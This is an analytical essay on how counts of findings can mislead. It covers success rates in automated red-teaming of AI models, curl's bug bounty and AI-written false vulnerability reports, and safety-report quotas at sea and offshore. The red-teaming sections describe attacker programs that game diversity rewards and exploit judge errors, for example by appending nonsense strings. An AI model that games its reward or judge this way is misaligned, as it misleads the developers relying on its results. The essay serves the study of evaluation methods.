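Developers also use programs to attack models, often having one language model write prompts for another. They can train the attacking program by rewarding it each time a judge, usually another program, rates an attack as successful. This creates the same incentive as paying a tester a piece rate, without the boredom or concern for reputation that can restrain a person.

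Suppose an automated red-teaming model has three methods, which work 30%, 10% and 5% of the time. It would have about 150 successes in 1,000 attempts if it divided them equally among the methods, and about 300 if it used only the first. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes the model towards the first method, even though the developer would then learn nothing about the weaknesses that the other two exploit.

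A diversity reward gives the program fewer points for attacks that resemble its earlier ones. In a simple version, the first success with a method earns 1 point, the second earns 1/2, the third earns 1/3, and so on. After three successes with the best method, another attempt with it has an expected reward of 0.30 × 1/4 = 0.075 points, compared with 0.10 for the untried second method, so the program does better by switching. If it always chooses the method with the highest expected reward, it will end up dividing its attempts almost equally among the three methods.

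The attack success rate then falls from 30% to about 15%, although the developer now knows about three weaknesses instead of one. A manager who judged the red team by its success rate would think its work had got worse, even though its search had improved. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier research that a high success rate can hide a lack of diversity, and mentions an "Attack Diversity Index" to use alongside the success rate. The paper reports this second-hand and doesn't say how common the problem is.

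A diversity reward can be gamed too, in ways that depend on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure compares wording, the program can earn the reward by adding irrelevant words to the same attack. If it compares meaning, two requests on different subjects may count as different even when they exploit the same weakness. If the reward for novelty is too large relative to the reward for success, the program may produce many varied attacks that don't work.

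### When the judge is wrong

A count of successes also depends on the judge. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed. The judge correctly flags all 50 as successes, but also flags 2% of the 9,950 failures. That adds 199 false successes, so the team reports 249, of which only about a fifth are real.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula for a single attempt at each prompt:

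expected attack success rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Here α is the real success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In the example, the result is 1 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0249, or about 2.5%, five times the real rate of 0.5%. The same judge does much less damage when more attacks work:

| Real successes in 10,000 attempts | False successes | Reported successes | Share that are real |
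|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 50 | 199 | 249 | 20% |
| 500 | 190 | 690 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 | 98% |

If the developer fixed every weakness behind the 50 real successes, the reported number would fall only from 249 to 200, so the red team could keep filing findings even though the model no longer failed.

Judge error matters most for models that are hard to attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 2% error would be four times the lower figure. The contest's judges were probably more accurate than that, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had actually taken the forbidden action, which leaves less to interpretation than rating text.

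False successes can arise without dishonesty, but people who gain from a high count have no reason to look for them. Participants in the 2025 challenge could ask AISI's experts to overrule the automated judge. They had no reason to appeal a mistaken acceptance, so the appeals probably corrected mostly mistaken rejections.

A program that trains against a faulty judge may learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may draw confused answers, which judges wrongly count as successes. In one study they discuss, the judge flagged answers that contained only a technical marker, and the researchers had to filter them out.

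A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine that exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and that a judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. They cite a real case where judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Few studies report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

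Human judges also disagree. When three reviewers rated 1,000 Anthropic transcripts that the original attackers had already rated, Ganguli and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for ratings reduced to success or failure. Two red teams with honest judges could therefore report quite different numbers of findings from the same transcripts.

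Harmless prompts can inflate the count of successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Any ordinary answer to an acceptable question could count as a successful attack. They don't accuse anyone of choosing such prompts on purpose, but a tester who needed a high success rate could get one that way.

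### One attempt or a hundred

Repetition can raise a success rate without any new attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. For 100 attempts that is 63%, and for 392 it is 98%.

Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 chances with each prompt (eight answers under each of 49 model settings), while the rival had one final answer. The two rates measure different things, so readers can't tell from them which method is better.

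Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how effective repetition alone would be. They took 160 prompts from another study, which had reported that 31% of them worked on the model Llama 2 7B without any disguise. They sent each prompt 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers, and 83% worked at least once. The original study's best method, out of 17 elaborate ones, had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but simple repetition came close to that method and beat many of the others.

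The formula for repeated attempts can mislead when it is applied to an average success rate, because prompts may differ widely. If every one of 100 prompts has a 1% chance of working, about 63 of them will work at least once when each is tried 100 times. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only that one prompt will work, however many times each is tried.

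Repeating a prompt also raises the chance that the judge wrongly records a success. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of the answers from a model that never misbehaves, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A red team that reports the share of prompts that "worked at least once" would then report a success rate of about 87% for a safe model. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge may treat similar answers alike, which would lower the figure.

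Governments and developers use competitions to compare models as well as to find flaws. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls them a "unique way to assess how secure" AI systems are. But the 2025 challenge and the benchmark that grew out of it have produced very different percentages:

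| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.47% to 6.49% | Breaks divided by chats, for the most and least resistant agents |
| 12.7% | Average success rate in the paper on the contest, which describes the rate as a share of "user sessions" |
| 20% to 60% | Forbidden behaviours that models showed after one attack from the benchmark |
| Nearly 100% for most models | Forbidden behaviours that models showed after ten attacks from the benchmark |
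| 100% | Forbidden behaviours that participants obtained from every agent at some point |

The average of 12.7% is higher than even the weakest agent's rate in the first row, so the two calculations must differ in what they count. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe shows how this can happen. Participants had 271,588 chats and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the chats and 12.8% of the submissions. Someone could make the models look safer by quoting the first percentage or more vulnerable by quoting the second.

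### Choosing attacks that fail

A developer that tests its own model usually wants a low attack success rate. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2022 that most organisations had strong reasons not to share red-team findings, which can embarrass them. A developer that does publish a success rate can lower it by allowing only one attempt per prompt, using a judge that misses successful attacks, or choosing weak attacks.

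Suppose a developer makes 500 attempts with strong new attacks and 100 succeed, a rate of 20%. If it then adds 4,500 attempts with old attacks that the model already resists, the total becomes 100 successes in 5,000 attempts, and the developer can truthfully report a rate of 2%. This kind of padding makes the testing look diligent and the findings look less important.

Weak tests have produced misleading results. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attacks adapted to each defence easily beat defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) argued that tests with fixed targets and non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. Both sources have links to Gray Swan, which profits from selling stronger tests, but the failure of defences with reported rates of 0% is hard to dismiss as marketing.

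None of this shows that a developer deliberately chose weak attacks. Attack techniques change quickly, so a test that was demanding when a developer selected it may be easy by the time the results appear. Strong attacks also require skilled people and money. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as records of stronger attacks that staff tried but left out of the published rate.

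## What happened to software bug bounties when reports became cheap to write?

In the pharmacy example, a tester who can write up a variant in three minutes may gain from padding even when new flaws pay ten times as much. Language models now let anyone write reports of software weaknesses at that kind of speed. One project where this happened is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He has written about its security reports throughout this period.

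### The bounty from 2019 to 2026

*The curl hackerone bug bounty* (Stenberg, 2019) offered up to $2,000 for a reported security problem. The programme ended on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that it had by then produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. That is an average of about $1,150 per vulnerability. A separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid the rewards for many years, so the curl team mainly lost time, rather than money, to bad reports.

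The team confirmed fewer than 5% of reports as vulnerabilities in 2025, down from more than 15% in earlier years, while the number of reports more than doubled, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The percentage fell more sharply than the number of real vulnerabilities reported. For example, if 100 reports a year at 15% became 200 at 5%, the number of real vulnerabilities would fall from 15 to 10, while the number of other reports that somebody has to read would rise from 85 to 190.

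By July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for baseless reports that people had an AI write. About 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) lists 21 examples of slop in *Death by a thousand slops*. One, marked critical, warned that the code changes for an earlier vulnerability were publicly visible, but all code changes in an open-source project are public.

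Obvious slop can explain only part of the decline. Without that 20% of reports, the confirmed share would still have been only 5 in 80, or about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, though less obviously. He also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years.

Stenberg sends weekly emails to a mailing list. Near the end of the bounty program, he counted six reports in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, twelve in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* and nine in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. Two of the 27 described real vulnerabilities. In January, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that some of them identified genuine bugs but none identified a vulnerability.

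It is hard to say how much of this was gaming. When Stenberg ended the bounty, he said he wanted to remove the incentive for "made up lies", and he complained of reporters who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability. But he had also written that many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. After a long discussion with one person he had publicly ridiculed, he reminded himself that such people are often misled and may learn from the experience. False reports waste as much of the team's time when the reporter trusted a chatbot as when the reporter made up the claim.

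### The cost of refuting a report

Three or four of the seven members of curl's security team typically worked on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. When the team confirmed one report in twenty, it spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have spent 10 to 80 hours, assuming the same effort per report.

The reporter spends far less time on each report than the curl team does. Suppose someone with no particular skill needs ten minutes to get a report from a chatbot and submit it, and has a 1% chance of the average reward of $1,150. That person would earn an average of $11.50 per report, or $69 an hour, and the curl team would spend at least nine hours dealing with each hour's reports. The team would spend that time even if the reports had no chance of a reward.

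Reviewers can't just skim reports, because checking even a bare claim that some code is unsafe means reading the code, trying to reproduce the problem and working out whether an attacker could use it. AI also made the reports longer, and one from December 2025 ran to 736 lines. The curl team had eight reports in one week of July 2025. At Stenberg's estimates, these would have taken between 12 and 96 hours, although some members may have had only three hours a week for curl. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was "effectively being DDoSed", a reference to attacks that flood a server with so many requests that it can't serve anyone else.

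Penalties did little to discourage bad reports. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but a newcomer can open another account. People often suggested an entry fee, but Stenberg decided against one because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real vulnerabilities to report.

The bounty doesn't fully explain curl's flood of reports, as Stenberg partly recognised. HackerOne gave him figures showing that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous four quarters, while curl's rose sharply. People reporting to those projects could use chatbots too, so rewards and easily written reports were not enough to cause a flood. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but he didn't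 know why curl suffered more than the others.

### Reports without payment

When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. On 25 February 2026, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". He cautioned that the move to GitHub might have contributed, and that people who sent in slop might not yet have found the new address.

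The curl team soon found that GitHub didn't suit it, partly because the team could not publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. This was a rough test of whether money had caused most of the reports. If it had, the number should have stayed low.

| Period | Payment | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
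|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

Instead, the number of reports doubled and their quality recovered. In the earlier example, 200 reports with 10 vulnerabilities would become 400 reports with about 60. Reports without a vulnerability would increase from 190 the year before to 340, although more of them now described real bugs that had no effect on security.

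When another user asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He had in fact stopped paying for reports, and some people who only wanted money may have left, but better tools probably explain most of the improvement. Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they did. He called this an unscientific poll, and people who had noticed nothing unusual had less reason to answer.

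Curl was already receiving good AI-assisted reports before its bounty ended, so whether AI wrote a report was a poor guide to whether it was worth reading. In mid-December 2025, curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found with AI tools, and two of the six reports it received that week were slop. Specialised tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Probably a dozen or more of the problems they found were vulnerabilities.

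Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the 87 from almost seven years of the bounty. The two totals aren't quite comparable, since the later one includes results from scans that curl had agreed to. But they show that curl still had plenty of vulnerabilities when the bounty ended. Stenberg had wondered whether earlier researchers had already found all the easy ones. If so, they had found only those that were easy to find with the tools available then.

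Most of the new vulnerabilities were minor. Curl's June release fixed 18, a record for the project, with four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The release planned for October covers 22, including one of high severity, only the third since 2021, Stenberg wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). The project learned of that one through a report, so a team that had stopped reading reports because most were trivial could have missed it.

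### Valid reports as a burden

Valid reports take more work than false ones. Once the curl team confirms a vulnerability, it has to write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code, and publish a detailed advisory. By late May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on them, that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

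In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. He later judged the break a success. One person emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored, and no emergency came up. He said he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited.

From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them, although this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. That autumn, the team also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability and began to treat more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

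By then, Stenberg wrote, slop was "practically gone", and every report in recent months had involved AI to some extent. Many came with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard to produce and now takes a prompt or two. A demonstration makes it easier to check that a bug exists, but the team still has to decide whether the bug matters. Many demonstrations relied on strange combinations of options that no real application was likely to use.

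Easy-to-produce demonstrations would probably save reviewers of AI red-team findings even less work than they save reviewers of software bug reports, since a single transcript doesn't show how often a chatbot fails.

### Claimed and confirmed vulnerabilities

AI companies also publish counts of vulnerabilities as evidence of what their models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which it considered dangerously good at finding security flaws. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's claim that in the weeks before its launch, the model had identified thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers.

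The organisers of a scheme for open-source projects offered Stenberg access to Mythos. After delays, someone who already had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and the team found barely any errors in those descriptions.

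Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other tools had found more bugs in curl. He also cautioned that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one program and an unusually well-tested one.

The five curl claims are also too few to show how many of the thousands were real. If they were a random sample of the model's claims, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, at 95% confidence. The developers of the affected programs would have to report how many claims they had accepted and fixed.

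Curl's later scans provide somewhat better evidence:

| Scan | What the scanners listed | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by 12 June | Not broken down |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

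The June figures come from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. Stenberg does not say that the firm called all 22 issues vulnerabilities, so one in 22 is not a fair measure of accuracy.

The November scan is more informative. It came from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that checks important open-source programs. The subject line of its first message to curl gave a count of 45 security vulnerabilities. One was reported as medium severity and the others as low. The curl team accepted five (11%), all as low severity. The one report that was completely wrong proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described.

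Yet 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. About 80% described ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in the year. The scan was good at finding bugs, and its main fault was that it labeled nearly all of them vulnerabilities. For advertising, the most useful figure is the 45 reports, rather than the 41 that led to fixes or the 5 that were vulnerabilities.

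This doesn't show that Anthropic inflated the number on purpose. Stenberg notes that AI models, like human reporters, are poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Curl's own count also warrants some scepticism, because the project decides what counts as a vulnerability in its own code, it had just raised its standard, and each acceptance meant more work for an exhausted team. A year earlier it might have accepted more than five. Since October, however, outsiders have been able to read the minor reports and object to the team's decisions.

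### The value of a public number

A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue that security teams around the world use to track weaknesses. Researchers can cite these identifiers as a record of achievement, so an identifier may be valuable to them even when nobody pays for the report. Curl can issue identifiers for its own code, but MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, can overrule it.

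Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a reporter who appealed to MITRE after curl refused to issue a CVE number for a bug. The bug could make curl wrongly accept a certificate, which a website uses to prove its identity, if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's ordinary naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attack would have needed special settings on the victim's computer as well as an impostor site with a matching certificate.

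The curl project had fixed the mistake on 8 December 2025 but considered the risk too small for a CVE. The appeal arrived in February 2026. MITRE asked the project for its reasons that month and again in May and June, and Stenberg gave much the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with the project on 24 June.

Stenberg said it makes one wonder why the number mattered so much, but he declined to speculate. The case is weak evidence that people collect identifiers to build their reputations. The bug was already gone from curl's current code by the time of the appeal, so the number could not have led to a fix there. It could still have warned users of older versions, and the reporter may sincerely have thought they needed a warning.

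The dispute shows more clearly that an unnecessary CVE identifier creates work mostly for organisations that use curl. For each new curl CVE, security teams around the world have to find out whether they use an affected version and update it if they do. If 10,000 organisations each spent one hour on a trivial CVE, that would total 10,000 hours, compared with the 12 or fewer that the curl team would typically spend assessing the report. Neither the reporter nor the curl team has much reason to take this work for others into account unless, like Stenberg, they choose to.

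The curl team considered dismissing every low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg explains that this wouldn't work, because a person who reported a real vulnerability could appeal and someone else would issue the CVE number. The team can only refuse cases it thinks would never affect a user. As it refuses more of them, curl's yearly CVE count may fall even if the code contains as many mistakes as before.

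## Do quotas for safety reports make workplaces safer?

Employers who ask their workers to report dangers usually get too few reports, unlike the curl team, which had more than it could read. Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, cites estimates that workers fail to report 59% to 70% of safety events in shipping and 50% to 96% in health care. Many shipping companies have responded by setting a minimum monthly quota of reports for each ship.

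A report can prevent accidents in two ways, according to Rasmussen (2013), who studied near misses on offshore installations. Somebody can correct the fault, or the organisation can learn from it and prevent similar accidents elsewhere. If a sailor reports a loose handrail, the crew can tighten it and the company can tell its other ships to check theirs. A quota affects whether the sailor writes the report, but not whether the crew or the company acts on it.

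### Three years at one shipping company

Bhattacharya, a master mariner at Teekay Marine, analysed the reports of an unnamed company with more than 50 ships. Its managers believed that more reporting led to fewer accidents. They required every ship to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. In 2017 they raised the hazard quota to 40 and offered a financial reward to the ship that reported the most.

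The company counted damage to property, releases of harmful substances and disruption to its business as incidents, as well as injuries.

| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards required in the year | 360 | 360 | 480 |
| Hazards reported | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near misses required in the year | 24 to 36 | 24 to 36 | 24 to 36 |
| Near misses reported | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
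| Correlation between hazard reports and incidents | 0.199 | 0.078 | -0.021 |

The correlations in the last row are all fairly close to zero, on a scale from -1 to 1, and none is statistically significant. They would be clearly negative if the ships that reported more hazards had been much safer than the others. Near-miss reports didn't predict incidents either, with correlations of 0.155, -0.122 and -0.184.

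The near-miss averages stayed within the required range in all three years, even as hazard reports more than quadrupled. One would expect this if crews filed roughly as many near misses as the company asked for, regardless of what happened on board. Individual ships varied more. Ten ships with the same number of incidents in 2017 reported between 23 and 48 near misses each.

The quota explains less about the hazard reports. In 2015 the average ship filed far fewer than the quota required. In 2016 the average more than doubled although the quota hadn't changed, perhaps because managers had begun to enforce it. In 2017 the quota rose by a third, to 40 a month, and reports rose by 87%, to twice the quota. The prize may have contributed, because a crew that hoped to win had no reason to stop at the quota.

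One ship reported 77 hazards in 2015 and 1,898 in 2017, while its incidents rose from two to five. The ship probably didn't have 25 times as many hazards. Its crew may have started to report what they used to ignore, or to split one problem into several entries. Bhattacharya also reproduces a randomly chosen monthly report from one ship's deck department, in which a cadet had logged all of the nearly 40 hazards. He took this as a reason to doubt the ship's safety culture. The officers seem to have left the quota to the most junior person available, though the cadet may have been writing down what others had noticed.

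The company made little use of near-miss reports beyond the ship that sent them. Each quarter it sent eight to ten of them to the whole fleet as alerts, or 32 to 40 a year. It received 1,844 reports in 2017, so about 2% reached other ships.

### What the correlations can and can't test

Every ship had the same quota throughout, so Bhattacharya couldn't compare ships or years with and without one. His correlations show whether ships that reported more had fewer incidents, but not how many incidents the fleet would have had without a quota.

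The figures are also imprecise. With 50 ships, the 95% confidence interval for the 2017 correlation runs from about -0.30 to 0.26, and -0.30 would be a modest but worthwhile benefit. If managers pressed accident-prone ships to report more hazards, that could also hide a benefit, because those ships would have had both more reports and more incidents.

Bhattacharya removed between seven and ten outliers a year, leaving 50 ships, because his statistical method assumes that the data follow a bell curve. This was unfortunate, because either padding or a real benefit would have been easiest to see in the ships with extreme numbers. A correlation based on the ships' ranks would have let him keep them.

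He didn't examine the content of the reports, so he couldn't separate useful ones from padding. He also studied only one company, so it is hard to know whether other fleets would show the same pattern.

The best evidence for the quota is that incidents per ship fell by about a third. Bhattacharya found no specific reason for this, but suggested that the company replacing eight older ships with five newer ones might have contributed. That change can't easily explain the whole fall. The fleet's incidents fell by about 100, from about 310 in 2016 to 211 in 2017. Even if the new ships had no incidents, the eight old ones would have needed to average more than 12 each in 2016, over twice the fleet's average, to account for the drop.

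The study doesn't show whether crews fixed more hazards or stopped recording minor incidents. Bhattacharya concludes that quotas increase reporting without reducing near misses and incidents, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that the ships that reported the most hazards weren't noticeably safer than the rest.

Bhattacharya's result for near misses has a similar problem. Ships that reported more hazards also reported more near misses, with significant correlations of 0.664, 0.475 and 0.323 over the three years. He considers this undesirable because finding and fixing hazards should make near misses rarer, but a crew that is diligent about one kind of report is probably diligent about the other. The correlation weakened as hazard reports soared, which fits Goodhart's law, although three years at one company can't establish that the quota or the prize was the cause.

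### Customers who ask for near misses

The shipping company's quota for near misses may have come from its customers. According to Bhattacharya, many large oil companies require two to four near-miss reports a month from the tankers they hire. That makes 24 to 48 a year, almost exactly the range he found among the ten ships in 2017.

For *A Field Study in Shipping*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Andersen (2018) interviewed ten people, including captains, shipowners' representatives and maritime officials. They described the oil companies' targets as a ritual with no clear purpose. People at every level questioned the targets, but safety managers had not raised the matter with the oil companies, and the result was distrust and bureaucracy. Bhattacharya recounts that nobody answered when Andersen suggested to one management team that they could make their ships twice as safe by doubling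 the required number of reports.

Yet Andersen's interviewees also thought the ritual made crews more aware of unsafe behaviour. That is a benefit, though we can't tell from ten interviews how large it is. A captain may also have no better way to show a distant customer that the crew is paying attention. But the customer receives a number, and can't easily tell from it whether the crew is attentive or just able to fill in forms.

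### Coffee spills and missing beef

Better evidence of worthless reports comes from Norway's offshore oil industry. In *Safety Management and "Paperwork"*, Lamvik, Bye and Torvatn drew on research projects between 2003 and 2008 that included interviews, observation and a survey of 187 managers on nine North Sea installations. The industry classed reports as red, yellow or green, from most to least serious, with about 600 green reports for every 15 yellow and one red. Managers considered the green reports so important that people had to know the figure of 600 to get a safety certificate for North Sea work.

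Some companies required a minimum number of reports per week, shift or month. Lamvik and colleagues write that they saw many examples of people inventing hazards to fill the quota. They don't say how many, or how they could tell that a hazard was invented, so their account is good evidence that people invented hazards but not of how often they did.

Lamvik and colleagues also found reports of spilled coffee, rotten fruit and a lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays, in the same system that workers used to report injuries and blocked emergency exits. The quota could explain these reports, but Lamvik and colleagues offer two other explanations. Some workers may sincerely have thought that the company wanted to hear about everything, and others may have been testing whether managers meant what they said about reporting by seeing if they would process even trivial complaints.

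The number of reports also caused harm. At one company, workers wrote more than 20 separate green reports about the same piece of equipment, and nobody acted because nobody had connected them. Each report was minor, but the repetition was important. In the survey, 34% of managers said following up safety reports seriously obstructed their operational work, though more said the same of e-mail (58%) and regular meetings (49%). Most of the managers (72%) spent less than three hours a day outside their offices.

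Quotas for minor reports rest on the belief that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Lamvik and colleagues think this is true only in some cases. If a nut falls from a drilling tower and later a bolt does, something bigger may well follow, so reporting the nut makes sense. A cut finger usually leads to nothing worse. They cite a refinery construction project where four gas leaks, a fire and another leak led to no immediate safety measures, while the many small injuries led to a ban on knives for scaffolders. A quota that counts every report equally gives workers no reason to report the nut rather than the cut finger.

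They suggest that managers instead spend less time on paperwork and deal with problems on the spot, as they say managers do on rigs in South East Asia, where the safety record was relatively good. The comparison is weak support because, as they acknowledge, the regions differ in many other ways, including staff continuity and culture.

### Do high counts mark a good safety culture?

Managers don't agree on whether a high number of reports is good news. Phimister, Oktem and colleagues (2003) interviewed more than 100 people at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites for *Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry*. Bhattacharya notes that eleven of the sites wanted the number of near-miss reports to rise or stay constant, while the other nine either had no view or wanted it to fall.

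By 1992, the Dutch safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf had observed near-miss reporting at two sites. At a chemical plant, reports quadrupled with no evidence that safety had improved, though the extra reports may still have been useful. At another site, senior managers announced that many reports meant poor safety. Workers then reported fewer near misses but probably had just as many, which is a reason not to treat a low count as an achievement.

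The total number of safety reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many events happen and what share of them staff report. Bhattacharya cites a range of 50% to 96% for the share of safety events that hospital staff fail to report. If two hospitals each had 1,000 events a year, and staff failed to report 96% of them in one and 50% in the other, the hospitals would record 40 and 500 events. The second would look more than twelve times as dangerous, although it is just as safe. A third hospital with 2,500 events and 80% under-reporting would also record 500.

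The types of reports staff file may be more informative than the total number. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (Van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) cites research by Lawton and Parker, who found that health-care staff were more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient and were likely to leave near misses unreported. A hospital with many near-miss reports for each harmful event may therefore have staff who are unusually willing to report. If the hospital set a quota for near-miss reports, this ratio would stop being a useful sign of willingness, because even unwilling staff would file them.

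Other evidence suggests that a good safety culture leads employees to report problems. *Near Miss Reporting Behavior and the Safety Climate* describes a University of Wisconsin-Madison study of three American chemical plants, where employees who thought their managers and supervisors were committed to safety were more willing to report near misses. This doesn't mean that requiring reports will produce a good safety culture.

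Even a workplace with an open culture and many reports can receive very few about a whole category of events. Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied a Dutch chemical plant where 200 employees and some contractors filed about two reports a day, without fear of punishment. The reports hardly ever mentioned mistakes that people had made and then corrected themselves. For 15 working days, 21 operators from one shift kept confidential diaries of such mistakes. They recorded 33 and said they would normally have reported only three.

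The operators said they didn't report the mistakes because they thought there was nothing to learn, that the system wasn't meant for such events, or that a mistake no longer mattered once they had put it right. None mentioned fear or shame. Yet on average they judged that the mistakes could have been as serious as the events usually reported at the plant. A quota would probably not have helped much, because the operators could have met it with the kinds of events they already reported.

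### The case for a temporary quota

Despite these problems, a quota may be better than no reports at all. After a fatal accident in a container ship's lift shaft, investigators found that the crew had filed no near-miss reports in the previous six months, according to Baird Maritime's *Near-missing the mark*. Poor communication had left the company's managers unaware of developing problems. With a quota, somebody would at least have asked why there had been no reports for six months.

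Workers have understandable reasons not to file safety reports. Some of those quoted in BehaviorLab's *Always Safe Q3 Observation of Hazards* (2022) worried that colleagues would think they were "out to get them", that a report could lead to long and stressful investigations, or that it could hurt their rig's reputation. Others were busy. A quota can help with some of these problems by showing workers that managers want reports, allowing them to spend time on reports, and giving them an excuse when they have to report a colleague's work.

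Quotas also seem to increase the number of reports. Bhattacharya cites a study of 129 ships that averaged nine near-miss reports a year, while the ships in his own study averaged about 30. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have defined near misses differently.

The strongest case for quotas is for temporary ones. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council accepted in 2016 that a quota might help establish the habit of reporting in a new programme, but warned that workers may file reports only to meet the number and may stop once they have met it. Weiss and Hughes suggested in 2015 that employers could set quotas until observation becomes a habit, then relax them without losing good reports. Bhattacharya summarises both arguments, but neither includes a test of what happens after a quota ends. The company he studied raised its quota instead of removing it.

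He cites a study of construction workers that gives some reason to keep such measures brief. Incentives had the most effect on safety in their first six months, and performance gradually declined after that. But incentives aren't quotas, and the decline might have happened anyway.

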